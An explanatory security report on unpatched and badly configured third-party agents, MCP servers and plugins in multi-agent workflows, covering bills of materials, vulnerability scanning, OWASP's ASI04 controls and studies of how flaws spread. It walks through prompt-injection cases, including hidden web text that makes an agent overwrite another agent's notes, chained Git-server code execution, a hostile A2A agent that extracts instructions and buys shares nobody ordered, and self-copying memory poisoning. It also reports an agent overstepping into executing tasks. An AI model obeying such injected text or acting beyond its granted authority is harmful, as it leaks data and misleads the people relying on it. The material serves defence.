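# Unpatched and insecurely configured third-party agents in multi-agent workflows: bills of materials, scanning and sandboxing

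## Third-party agents, known flaws and insecure defaults

In a multi-agent workflow, several AI agents work on a job together, passing instructions, results or shared notes to one another. Companies build such workflows to write software, handle customer requests and prepare reports, and they usually get some of the agents, tool servers and plugins from vendors and open-source projects. Some of these components have publicly known flaws that nobody has patched, and others have default settings that leave them open to anyone who can reach them over the network. Securing them mostly involves ordinary software security practices, such as keeping a list of components, scanning it for known flaws, checking settings, isolating risky components and installing patches. Agents complicate each of these steps because they can pick up new components while they run and because they act on what other agents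 have written.

### Agents and orchestrators

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, loosely defines it as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. In current products, a large language model reads the task, chooses a step, calls a tool such as a web search or a database query, reads the result and chooses the next step. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, lists planning, memory and tool use as the typical capabilities. Tool use matters most here because tools can act on the model's output, for example by deleting a file or sending an email.

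When several agents share a task, an orchestrator hands out the steps and collects the results. It can be an agent itself or an ordinary program, and OWASP describes a range from hard-coded sequences to fully conversational designs in which the model decides what happens next. In one OWASP example, a coordinating agent for a software release assigns deployment planning to one specialist agent, monitoring to another and any rollback to a third. Sub-agents can have their own sub-agents, several layers down.

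### How outside code enters

The least visible route is the agent framework, a library such as LangChain, AutoGen or CrewAI that supplies the loop of model calls, memory and tool handling. A developer who imports one also imports every package it relies on, and every package those rely on (the transitive dependencies). In *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, Velida notes that the deep dependency trees of such frameworks are hard to audit. He built a health-data agent called Biotrackr, and four of its core packages were still pre-release versions.

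An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and a Linux Foundation body now governs. The agent's application opens a session with the server, requests a list of its tools, and receives a name, description and input format for each. The language model reads those descriptions as text and chooses a tool, then the server runs it and returns the result. An outside author therefore supplies both the code that runs and part of the text the model reads. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reports over 10,000 active servers and 177,000 registered tools in early 2026. Anyone can publish a server, and the less popular ones get little security scrutiny. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of tools that make changes rather than only read data rose from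 27% to 65%.

A skill or plugin is a smaller package, often instructions with a few scripts, that an agent loads for one kind of job. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a research survey, counts reusable skills among the third-party parts that agents now depend on. It warns that later updates can change how a component behaves, so one that was harmless when installed may become harmful.

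A workflow can also use a third-party agent without installing it. Through A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, one agent delegates a task to another, which may run on a different company's machines. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* distinguishes A2A, which carries communication between agents, from MCP, which connects agents to tools and resources. The workflow's operator sees what is sent to the remote agent and what comes back, but cannot scan or patch the agent's code.

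In all these routes, agents can add components while they run, which ordinary software mostly doesn't do. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), the co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes agents that load third-party tools, prompt packs, MCP endpoints and other agents at runtime without strong verification. A list of components that was complete on the day of deployment can be wrong a week later. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about tools that an agent discovers, whose behaviour was not set at deployment.

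### An invented workflow

In a hypothetical example, a purchasing department vets new suppliers using a workflow with four components, which starts when an employee types in a supplier's name.

- The **orchestrator** splits the request into steps and collects the results.
- The **document reader** opens the contracts and invoices that the department holds on the supplier.
- The **research agent** searches the web and a paid database of company records. It holds an API token, a secret string that the database accepts as proof of the department's account.
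- The **report writer** merges the findings into a briefing and emails it.

The department wrote all of these itself except the research agent, which it got from an outside vendor and runs on its own server. All four read and write one shared folder of notes. The research agent cannot access the contracts or send mail.

### From discovery to patch

A known vulnerability is a security flaw with a public record. Suppose the vendor built the research agent on an open-source library that parses web pages, and a researcher discovers that a specially written page can make the library run commands chosen by the page's author. The researcher reports this privately to the library's maintainers. An organisation authorised by the CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the international register of such flaws) reserves an identifier made up of "CVE", the year and a number. The maintainers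 release a corrected version, and the CVE record becomes public with a description of the flaw and the affected versions. Databases such as the US National Vulnerability Database and Open Source Vulnerabilities carry the record, and scanning tools match it against an operator's components.

The flaw stays exploitable in the purchasing department's research agent until the vendor notices the record, rebuilds the agent with the corrected library and releases a new version, and the department installs it. The department never chose the library and may not know that the agent contains it. Publication meanwhile helps attackers too, because they can compare the old code with the new and work out what the fix repaired. OWASP's advice for ordinary software, which myctrl.tools reproduces, is therefore to track the dependencies of dependencies as well as the direct ones, and to monitor vulnerability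 databases continuously.

Events do not always follow that order. Some records appear before a fix exists, and some maintainers fix a flaw quietly without requesting a CVE number. A clean scan shows only that no public record matched, so the package may still have flaws. Velida says that few people use his pre-release packages, so fewer people find their bugs, and that a change between two previews can weaken security without appearing in any CVE.

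### Patched and still open

An insecure default is a factory setting that leaves a component open unless the operator changes it. Vendors usually choose such settings to make the product easy to try. The invented research agent might ship with a control page that accepts connections from any address and requires no password. That is tolerable on a developer's laptop, but on a server that the whole company can reach, it lets anyone on the network give the agent orders.

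The department could install every update on the day of release and the page would stay open. The program is doing what its author designed it to do, so there is often no CVE record and nothing to patch. (Some defaults are bad enough to earn a CVE number, and the vendor then ships a safer one. Even so, an upgrade may keep the old settings file, and existing installations stay as they were.)

Some experimental evidence supports taking settings as seriously as code. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same application in CrewAI and in AutoGen and ran the same nine attack scenarios on both. The outcomes included stolen credentials and remote code execution. Most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe connections to tools rather than from the framework, which suggests that patching the framework would leave most of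 them in place. Because Unit 42 built both targets itself, the test shows where weaknesses can come from but doesn't measure how often real deployments have them.

An operator's habits can have the same effect as an insecure default. The checklist in OWASP's *MCP04:2025*, which covers the MCP supply chain, includes version references that float to "latest", missing inventories, unsandboxed third-party components, and plugins that can make unreviewed network calls.

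### Vulnerable, badly configured or malicious

| Case | What is wrong | In the invented workflow | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | A mistake in the code | The research agent's web-page library has a public flaw | Install the corrected version |
| Badly configured | A setting or permission that is too open | The control page asks for no password | Change the setting |
| Malicious | Someone built or altered the component to do harm | An update copies the API token to a stranger | Remove the component and replace every secret it held |

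A scan against CVE records is good at finding vulnerable components, but it misses most bad settings, as well as malicious code that nobody has reported yet. An early draft of OWASP's guidance, *ASI04*, describes a malicious MCP server on the npm package registry that posed as a connector for the email service Postmark and secretly copied its users' emails to the attacker. Reputable vendors can also distribute malicious code. In another case from the draft, an attacker added a destructive prompt to the code repository of Amazon's Q coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly published it in version 1.84.0, though the prompt failed to run as intended.

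Attackers can also exploit abandoned or outdated software. Acharya and Gupta list an attack in which someone claims the package name of an abandoned server, and another in which a server reverts to an older version with known vulnerabilities after the newer version has passed its security checks.

The distinction between malicious and vulnerable agents matters because they call for different checks and remedies. A digital signature proves who published a package and that nobody has altered it since, but a properly signed research agent can still carry a two-year-old flaw. Limiting what an agent can reach contains both threats, because an intruder who exploits a legitimate but vulnerable research agent can end up holding the same API token as someone who wrote a malicious one.

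### What OWASP lists as ASI04

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, developed with more than 100 experts, on 9 December 2025. The fourth entry, ASI04, is "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". According to the definition quoted by Resilient Cyber, these vulnerabilities arise when third parties provide agents, tools and related artefacts that may be "malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit". The entry covers models, datasets, plugins, MCP servers, registries and other agents. Unlike older supply-chain advice, it stresses components that agents assemble at runtime.

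Read literally, that definition excludes components that are merely buggy, but the published examples include them. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's summary, lists vulnerable third-party agents in orchestrated workflows alongside malicious MCP servers and poisoned prompt templates. Accidental weakness looks like a later addition, because all four common examples in the early draft began with an attacker planting or faking something. The list's announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, still emphasizes sabotage. It illustrates ASI04 with an exploit of GitHub's MCP server and describes how easily attackers could poison runtime components.

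An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. With an SBOM, according to bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth*, an operator can answer "are we affected?" in minutes instead of days. An AIBOM extends the list to AI parts such as models and datasets. AIBOMs are needed, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, because agentic systems assemble tools, prompts, models and other agents at runtime. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, network addresses, credentials and system functions a program can reach. It doesn't fix flaws in the program, but it limits what an attacker gains by taking the program over.

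Velida quotes nine controls from the ASI04 entry. In short form they ask an operator to:

- sign manifests, prompts and tool definitions, keep SBOMs and AIBOMs, and use curated registries;
- allow only approved packages, pin their versions, look for lookalike names and reject anything unsigned;
- run sensitive agents in sandboxed containers, and require builds that anyone can reproduce;
- put prompts, orchestration scripts and memory schemas under version control with peer review;
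- authenticate agents to one another and sign the messages between them;
- recheck signatures, hashes and bills of materials at runtime, and monitor behaviour;
- pin prompts, tools and configuration by content hash, and release changes in stages with automatic rollback;
- build a kill switch that can disable a tool, prompt or agent connection everywhere at once;
- design the system on the assumption that any agent component may fail or fall to an attacker.

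As worded, none of the nine items on the ASI04 list covers scanning for known vulnerabilities, installing patches by a deadline or reviewing factory settings. A signed, approved and pinned research agent would satisfy most of the list even if its web-page library had an old flaw. Pinning would also keep the agent at the vulnerable version until somebody changed the pin. The controls that help against accidental weakness are the inventory, which a scan needs as input, and those that limit or cut off a component that has already failed. OWASP covers patching in its general guidance, and the early draft of ASI04 included advice to establish traditional hygiene first, so the omission is less serious than it looks. But someone who works from the ASI04 list alone could miss these steps.

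Velida fills the gap himself with weekly automated scans of his packages. By his own count, Biotrackr meets five of the nine controls fully and four in part, and it does not yet generate an SBOM. It is also an easy case, because it has one agent and a fixed set of twelve tools defined in compiled code. He thinks the controls he has yet to build become necessary once a system loads tools dynamically, connects to MCP servers or runs several agents.

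## How a flaw in one agent reaches the rest of the workflow

In the invented purchasing department, the research agent has no access to the contracts and cannot send email. An attacker who exploits that agent may still learn contract terms or change what the department emails, because the other three components read the research agent's output and act on it. How far a flaw's effects spread depends on what the vulnerable code changes, whether that change comes back to the model, and what the next agent has permission to do.

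### From trigger to result

A flaw does nothing until some input triggers it. In an agent, the language model usually writes that input, because it chooses the tool and fills in the arguments, such as a file name or a search term. An attacker can therefore trigger the flaw without connecting to the vulnerable tool, by placing text where the model will read it, on a web page or in a document, and wording it so that the model treats it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

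Once triggered, the vulnerable code does something it shouldn't, such as reading a file outside its folder or sending a password to the wrong server. The tool then returns a result to the host, the application that runs the agent and carries data between its tools and its model. The host may trim the result, remove fields or convert attachments before passing it to the model. The model uses the result to choose the next step and eventually sends its own output to the orchestrator or another agent.

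### How far known flaws travelled in OSCAR

Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, traced known flaws along this path. They selected 52 cases from the Open Source Vulnerabilities database, covering 49 open-source projects: MCP servers, agent tools and the packages these depend on. For each case they built an input that met the conditions for triggering the flaw, ran a complete agent task, and recorded everything from the user's request to the agent's last action. Three researchers then read the recordings.

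In 51 of the 52 cases the flaw had a real effect on security. Information leaked in 32 cases, the program reached a resource outside its remit in 28, a routing or authorisation rule failed in 18, and something outside the program changed in 15. (One flaw could do several of these.)

In 32 of the 51 cases (62.7%), the effect was still visible in what the model read, though these are not necessarily the 32 cases that leaked information. In another 15, the effect entered the tool's return path but disappeared before the model saw it, because the host redacted the relevant text (nine cases) or lost it while converting an image or embedded file (six cases). In the remaining four, the effect stayed in the underlying program or its files and left no trace in the tool's result.

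An effect can do damage even if it never reaches the model. If a tool wrongly overwrites a file, another agent may open the damaged file an hour later. Such effects are also harder to notice, since anyone who reviewed only what the model had read would have missed 19 of the 51 effects.

Ji and colleagues then automated the analysis in a tool called OSCAR. It runs a task twice with the same input, host settings and network, once with the vulnerable version of a component and once with the fixed version. A difference between the runs may come from the flaw, but a new release often changes other things too. OSCAR therefore uses the CVE record and the patch to identify what triggers the flaw and which behaviour the fix removed, and keeps only the differences that match. It treats the earliest match as the start of the flaw's effect and traces that effect through files, tool results and host processing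 towards the model.

OSCAR correctly classified 27 of the 28 fresh cases with a real effect and 21 of the 22 without one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of real effects it found, was 96.4%. A simpler check, which tests only whether the agent can reach the vulnerable code, found all 28 effects but also raised 16 false alarms. Dropping the run with the fixed version cut OSCAR's F1 to 88.1%. OSCAR also correctly identified how far the effect got in 24 of the 28 cases.

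The 51 out of 52 means that known flaws still work inside an agent once triggered, and the 62.7% describes how far the effects then spread. None of these figures measures how often attacks occur, because the researchers had no record of natural agent workloads and constructed the triggering inputs themselves.

In a further test, somewhat closer to normal use, the team set up ARIS, an open-source system that coordinates several agents for research work, with five different agent hosts. A scanner found 303 distinct CVE numbers among the hosts' dependencies. Only 25 flaw instances were reachable through normal functions, and OSCAR confirmed an effect in nine of them. Five of the nine reached the model. In the other 16 instances, OSCAR found no effect or lacked the evidence to decide. The tasks followed each host's documentation, but the researchers arranged the conditions the flaws needed, such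 as a stored password and a server they controlled.

OSCAR traces one agent and its tools. The effects of a flaw there can reach other agents through returned text, shared files or memory, shared credentials and delegated authority.

### Returned text

The calling agent reads the result it requested, so an attacker who controls the research agent can return a company profile with a false credit rating, which the report writer has no obvious reason to doubt. The profile can also contain an instruction, such as telling the orchestrator to fetch the supplier's contracts and include them in the next search. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such requests are effective even between organisations because receiving agents trust upstream output by default, and it treats that trust as a route for contagion in its own right.

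*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et al., 2025) tested whether models follow commands from other agents more readily than commands from people or documents. The study gave 18 models a disguised command that installed malware. Seventeen ran it at least once when it came directly from a user, and 15 did when it was hidden in a document that the model retrieved. All 18 did when one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent that could use a terminal.

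The result supports the idea that agents trust each other too much, but the gap is only one model in the first comparison and three in the second. A model counted as vulnerable if any one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. The second agent's only job was to carry out what the first one sent, and the system prompts contained almost no security advice. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

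### Shared files and memory

If the department shut down an exploited research agent, its notes would remain in the shared folder, and the report writer would still find them the next morning. The research agent can also read whatever the document reader has written in the folder about the contracts.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) used simulations to measure how far hostile text can spread by this route. Each person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not contact one another, but people exchanged files. An assistant read a poisoned report, stored the hostile instructions in its memory, and copied them into the next document it wrote, which someone else's assistant then read. In the larger simulations, the instructions reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight hand-offs.

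The researchers had tuned the instructions for each model, and the assistants sent their drafts to the attacker's server, which inserted a clean copy of the instructions. Without that server, the instructions degraded as assistants summarised and paraphrased them. A rule that blocks connections to unknown outside addresses stops this form of the attack, though assistants can still pass on weaker copies without the server.

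### Shared credentials

An attacker who copies the research agent's API token can query the company database from another machine, even after the department has cleaned up the agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of identity and permissions in multi-agent systems, lists this token replay among its main threats. If all the department's agents used the same token, a flaw in one agent would expose everything any of them could query, and cancelling the token would stop them all.

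A credential can also leak without anyone breaking into the agent. One flaw that Ji and colleagues tested is in Requests, a Python library for making web requests. Under certain conditions, the vulnerable version sends a stored credential meant for one server to a different server. In the host OpenCode, the credential came back in the tool's result, and OpenCode included it in the next request to the model. From there, an agent could repeat it in a shared note or a message to another agent.

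### Delegated authority

An exploited agent can use another agent that has more permissions to act for it. For example, the research agent may send a request through the orchestrator that causes the document reader to open a contract. Security engineers call the document reader a confused deputy here, because it uses its own permission to open the file for the attacker's purpose.

Workflows are prone to this because they often delegate implicitly. The document reader isn't given explicit permission limited to one supplier's contracts and one request, so it infers from a message that the request is legitimate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the result authority drift, in which the permission used at the end of the chain is broader, longer-lived or harder to trace than the one the user granted at the start. An agent can also inherit permissions that its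 role shouldn't have. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of an agent meant only to verify other agents' work that inherits the power to execute tasks and begins doing so.

Checking where a request originated helps but does not stop every attack. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a four-party healthcare reimbursement workflow that verified both the sender of each request and the source of its authority. It rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack and missed the other because it had no rule that authority must narrow as agents pass it down. In a separate test, an intermediary that held the shared key used to certify authority could rewrite that authority and certify the new version. An attacker who exploited a flaw in an agent holding such a key could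 do the same.

Human approval also gives only partial protection. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) reports 104 verified flaws in 11 agents. These flaws could let hostile content in a skill run commands or read and change files with the agent's authority. Approval prompts in eight of the agents covered 89 of the flaws, but 31 of those 89 remained exploitable.

### Anthropic's Git server

The original mistake can be small, as it was in Anthropic's mcp-server-git. This server lets agents use Git, which developers use to track changes to the files in a folder, called a repository. An operator can start the server with a setting that names one repository, and would expect the agent to stay inside it.

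The server accepted the setting for the permitted repository path but did not check the path in each tool call against it. This flaw, CVE-2025-68145, let an agent work on any repository that the server's process could open. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the fix works out the true location of both paths and checks that the requested one lies inside the permitted one.

CVE-2025-68144 affects the tools that compare versions of files and switch between them. These tools take the name of a version as an argument, but they passed it to Git's command line without checking it. Git treats a value that starts with a dash as an option, and one of its options writes output to a file the caller chooses. An attacker who influenced the argument could therefore overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) explains that the corrected server rejects values that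 start with a dash and confirms that any other value names a real version.

Cyata, the security company that discovered the flaws, also found that the server would turn any folder into a repository (CVE-2025-68143). Its *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* describes how this became much more serious when combined with a second MCP server that writes ordinary files. Git can run commands specified in a repository's settings. In Cyata's attack, the Git server created a repository, the file server wrote the settings, and a routine Git operation then ran the attacker's command. Neither server needed a tool for running commands. The attack could start when the agent read a web page or project description containing malicious instructions.

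A review of either server alone could easily miss that combination. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), which presents a method for testing agents with several tools, points out more generally that testing one tool at a time misses flaws that appear only when data moves between tools. Cyata therefore advises operators to check which MCP servers run together.

Public sources differ on how serious the flaws are. The Hacker News (2026) gave CVE-2025-68144 a score of 8.1 and CVE-2025-68145 a score of 7.1 under version 3 of CVSS, the standard ten-point severity scale. It gave both flaws scores between 6 and 6.5 under version 4. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) rates both as Critical and describes CVE-2025-68144 as a way to run shell commands. The advisory describes overwriting files, which fits the code Cyata published, so the lower ratings look more accurate for each flaw alone.

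Sources also differ on which version fixed the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) gives 2025.12.17 in its description and 2025.12.18 in its machine-readable data. GitLab and Cyata give 2025.12.18, which is the safer version to require. Cyata first reported the missing path check on 24 June 2025, and the fix came on 17 December, so even operators who updated promptly ran vulnerable code for almost six months.

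CVSS version 4 scores harm to the vulnerable program separately from harm to other systems. For CVE-2025-68144, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026) records no harm to the server itself and serious harm elsewhere. In September 2026 a different Git server was found to have almost the same flaw, again involving a leading dash. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) records serious harm to that server and none elsewhere, with a score of 8.7. An operator who ranks findings by score alone would treat these similar flaws quite differently.

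### The same flaw in the purchasing department

Suppose the research agent saves its summaries with a file tool that the department has restricted to one subfolder of the shared notes. Like mcp-server-git, the tool has a setting for this restriction but does not enforce it. A supplier with a history of disputed invoices wants the agent's report on it to show no problems.

1. An employee types in the supplier's name, and the orchestrator passes it to the research agent.
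2. The research agent opens the supplier's website. Hidden text on the page tells it to save its summary under the name of a file in the document reader's subfolder.
3. The model follows the instruction. The tool doesn't compare the path with its setting, so it overwrites the document reader's notes on the disputed invoices.
4. The tool reports that it saved the file. Nothing in that message looks wrong to the model or to someone reading the log.
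5. The report writer opens the notes, finds no disputes, and emails a favourable briefing.

The research agent never opened a contract or sent an email, so a review of its permissions would show that it had followed the department's rules. The attack worked because the report writer trusted a file that the research agent should not have been able to change. If the same tool could also read outside its subfolder, the attacker could have the research agent load the document reader's notes and put contract details into a web request. The corrected tool's path check would stop both attacks, but the hidden text would still reach the model and could distort the research agent's summary.

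### Unit 42's attacks on groups of agents

In May 2025, Unit 42 attacked matching investment assistants built with CrewAI and AutoGen. Each had three agents: an orchestration agent that talked to the customer, a news agent that searched and read web pages, and a stock agent with a portfolio database and a tool that ran Python code. Customers could message only the orchestration agent, but it forwarded their requests, so an attacker with ordinary customer access reached the other agents' tools.

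The news agent's web reader fetched pages from a private server on the internal network. The stock agent's code tool read the kind of credential files someone might leave within its reach by mistake, and obtained the access token of the cloud machine it ran on.

Two of the nine attacks used conventional software flaws in the stock agent's tools. One tool let text from the request become part of a database command, which exposed every user's transactions. Another returned any transaction when given its number, without checking whether it belonged to the caller. A request that exploits this second flaw looks innocent, so a filter for hostile prompts has little to detect. Unit 42 lists only one remedy for it, which is to scan the tool for vulnerabilities.

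In October 2025 Unit 42 demonstrated two attacks by a hostile agent inside a workflow. In the first, a financial assistant used A2A to delegate a request for market news to a remote research assistant that the attacker controlled. Before answering, the research assistant asked harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant replied with its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant slipped in extra instructions, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

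Neither demonstration involved a flaw in A2A itself. The research assistant exploited the financial assistant's trust, and it could adapt its questions to the replies because the protocol keeps the conversation's history. Unit 42 had not seen the technique used in a real attack. The research assistant was designed to be malicious, but an attacker who took over an honest vendor's unpatched agent would have the same position in the conversation. Checking the agent's signed identity would not reveal the takeover.

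### Do several agents make an ordinary flaw worse?

Security companies often say that a flaw in one agent spreads to the rest of the workflow. According to CovertSwarm's *Inject one agent, own them all*, a compromised agent "cascades through every trusted collaborator". But its main scenario is an illustration, and the published experiments measure several different things.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. It found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, while teams with a central orchestrator amplified them 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure reflects mistakes that nobody checked before they entered the combined answer. It does not measure errors spreading from one agent to another, because the independent agents exchanged no messages. Both factors come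 from the agents' working records, and the effect on finished tasks was much smaller. Single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, independent teams 37.0%, and teams with an orchestrator 46.3%. The errors were all ordinary reasoning errors, with no attacker or software flaw involved.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured how errors spread by planting one in a group of agents and counting how many had adopted it after each message. In chain-shaped workflows, the error spread step by step. Agents were more likely to accept it when they received it from several others at once. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which hostile images or self-copying text spread through groups of agents. One of those experiments also found that defences against such spread can make agents worse at working together.

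| Evidence | What started the trouble | What the researchers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Known software flaws, triggered on purpose | One agent and its tools |
| Cyata | Software flaws reached by prompt injection | One assistant and two tool servers |
| *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* | Hostile skill content | One agent at a time |
| Unit 42, May 2025 | Hostile requests, weak tools and settings | Three agents in one application |
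| Unit 42, October 2025 | A hostile agent | Two agents in conversation |
| Lupinacci and colleagues | A planted command | One agent passing it to another |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Planted, self-copying text | Spread among many assistants |
| *From Spark to Fire* | A planted error | Spread among several agents |
| Kim and colleagues | Ordinary reasoning errors | The combined output of a team |

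None of these studies starts with an accidental software flaw and counts how many other agents it affects. Together, their results don't show that the 62.7% of effects that reach the model would then spread to most of the agents. Researchers wrote the text in the spread experiments to make agents copy it, whereas what reaches the model after a software flaw is often a leaked file or a stray password, with no instruction to copy it.

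Several agents can also have the same flaw without passing it to one another. In the ARIS test, six of the nine confirmed effects came from two packages, each of which affected three hosts. An operator could mistake this for spread and isolate the agents from one another, which would leave the flaw in place until the shared package was updated.

The amplification claim is therefore strongest where an attacker uses a flaw to insert instructions that other agents will follow. For a leak or a damaged file, the number of agents probably matters less than who reads the folder and which credentials are within reach. Unit 42 considers conversational attacks less likely where one administrator controls all the agents. The purchasing department only partly meets that condition because it runs the research agent on its own server but depends on an outside vendor for the code.

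## How common unpatched and badly configured agents are

Nobody has published how many working multi-agent workflows contain an agent with a known, unpatched flaw or an insecure default. The available figures come from CVE records, scans of public source code, transcripts of coding sessions and a rating of commercial products. They range from a few per cent to 86%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Most of the counts concern MCP servers, whose code is often public, and none specifically covers remote agents that a workflow reaches through A2A.

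### Flaws on the public record

He and colleagues searched the CVE database for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that contained "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol". They found 119, or 108 after removing duplicates and invalid entries. In 72 of those, "MCP" meant something else, as in records about chip packaging or Linux drivers. Eight more mentioned the protocol only in passing, and another four were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

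Of the 24 flaws, 14 are rated Critical and seven High, together 87.5% of the total. Eighteen involve poor input validation, where a program passes a value it has received to a command line, file path or parser without checking it. Eleven are in servers, eight in clients (the programs that connect an agent to its servers) and five in the shared development kits that programmers use to build both. In one of the kit flaws, the TypeScript kit shipped with a protection switched off by default, so a malicious web page could reach an MCP server running on the visitor's computer. Version 1.24.0 switched the protection on, but each project built with the kit stayed exposed until its developers updated the kit.

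The 87.5% describes the severity of recorded flaws. It can't be converted into a share of servers because the dataset doesn't count servers without flaws. With only 24 records, a few scores can also change the percentage noticeably. Three records come from mcp-server-git, and using the lower CVSS version 4 scores for two of them would reduce the share to 79%.

A flaw enters the dataset only if somebody looked for it, reported it and named the protocol in the record. Researchers tend to examine well-known projects and to report serious flaws first, so minor flaws and obscure servers are probably underrepresented. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, gives some outside support to the emphasis on ordinary coding mistakes, describing the servers' weaknesses as "mundane".

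### Scans of open-source servers

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers, 343 from the official MCP collection and 1,556 from a GitHub search. They used SonarQube, a general-purpose tool that looks for risky patterns in source code without running it (static analysis), and report that 7.2% of the servers had at least one vulnerability. The most common kind was an exposed credential, such as an API key written into the code, which affected 3.6%. They also ran mcp-scan, a tool made for MCP, on a subset of the servers and report a rate of 5.5% for tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hostile instructions.

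The paper also reports 277 vulnerabilities in 42 servers. Forty-two is 2.2% of 1,899, so the 7.2% must be a share of a smaller number of servers. Two of the researchers reviewed 25 of the vulnerabilities by hand to check whether language models had categorized them correctly. This review provides little evidence about whether an attacker could exploit them.

Hasan and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research that found a security issue in 46% of Python packages. This comparison doesn't show that MCP servers are safer, because the earlier research used different tools and the typical server in Hasan's sample had under 1,000 lines of code, so there was less code that could contain mistakes.

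Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, also used static analysis. They ran two code-analysis tools, CodeQL and Joern, on 222 Python servers with more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and added a Cisco scanner for some of them. In 191 servers (86%), the tools reported at least one weakness that matched an entry in CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Of the 15,962 findings, 30.4% were missing authorisation checks, which appeared in 154 servers. Missing authentication appeared in 129 servers.

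Differences in tools and rules probably explain much of the gap between 7.2% and 86%. For Joern, the team had a language model draft 54 search rules and revised them until they ran without errors, which doesn't test whether the code they match is vulnerable. A missing login also may not matter if the server runs on one person's laptop and accepts input only from the program that started it. The team reported its findings to the projects' owners, but the paper gives no count of how many were real. The 86% is best read as the share of servers with findings to review.

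Kumar and colleagues also put about two-thirds of the affected servers in their High or Very High risk bands. The scale for those bands runs from the lowest score in the sample to the highest, so they show only how risky a server is relative to the others.

Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, ran the servers instead of only reading their code. They started from a public list of 13,875 records and kept Python and JavaScript projects that had at least ten stars and were still active. Of these, 1,404 offered at least one tool. Most of the 1,404 failed to install, crashed, or needed an account with an outside service, and 273 completed at least one tool call.

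ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that tests software with unusual inputs. It uses a language model to choose suitable checks for each argument of a tool based on the tool's description, so it tests a file path differently from a web address. It then sends each tool hostile values for 60 seconds. It reports a problem if the tool accepts a value it should refuse, or reaches a file or address outside its limits.

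This produced 508 candidate bugs on 147 servers. The researchers tried to reproduce each one and read the code to see what the server was for, so that they wouldn't blame a script runner for running scripts. They rejected 103 candidates and merged 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs affect 343 tools on 118 servers, or 43% of the servers tested. (There are more tools than bugs because several tools can share one faulty piece of code.)

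This scan's findings are by far the best confirmed of the three, but many of the bugs are fairly minor. In 115 cases the tool returned hostile text without neutralising it, and in 58 a caller could write false lines into a log. Another 64 let a caller reach files outside the permitted folder, much like the missing path check in mcp-server-git, and three let a caller run operating-system commands. The researchers treated every argument as potentially hostile and did not test whether an attacker could get a model to send a hostile one.

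The 43% also applies only to servers that ran. If all the untested servers among the 1,404 were sound, the share would be 8%. That is unlikely, but nobody knows how the untested servers compare with the tested ones. A component like the purchasing department's research agent would probably have dropped out of the study because it needs a token for a paid database.

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* compared security issues in 9,695 servers with their listings in public directories and found that popularity, recent activity and verification badges were not reliable signs of security. The two scans that required a minimum number of stars may therefore not have favoured safer software.

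### Archived servers that coding agents still install

Ananto and colleagues left out archived projects, which their owners no longer maintain, but an operator's agents may still use them. Glow Labs, the research team of the security company Glow, examined transcripts of real sessions with AI coding agents and found the agents installing deprecated MCP servers, a pattern it named MCPhantom. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, describes a typical request, in which a developer tells the agent to set up a GitHub server without naming a package. GitHub maintains its own server, but the agent chose an old reference server from Anthropic that, according to its repository, will receive no security updates.

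Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have supplied the old name from its model's training data, and in 2% the user had asked for the package by name. These percentages describe where the name came from, not how often coding agents choose a deprecated server. Measuring that would require a count of all the sessions in which they chose any server.

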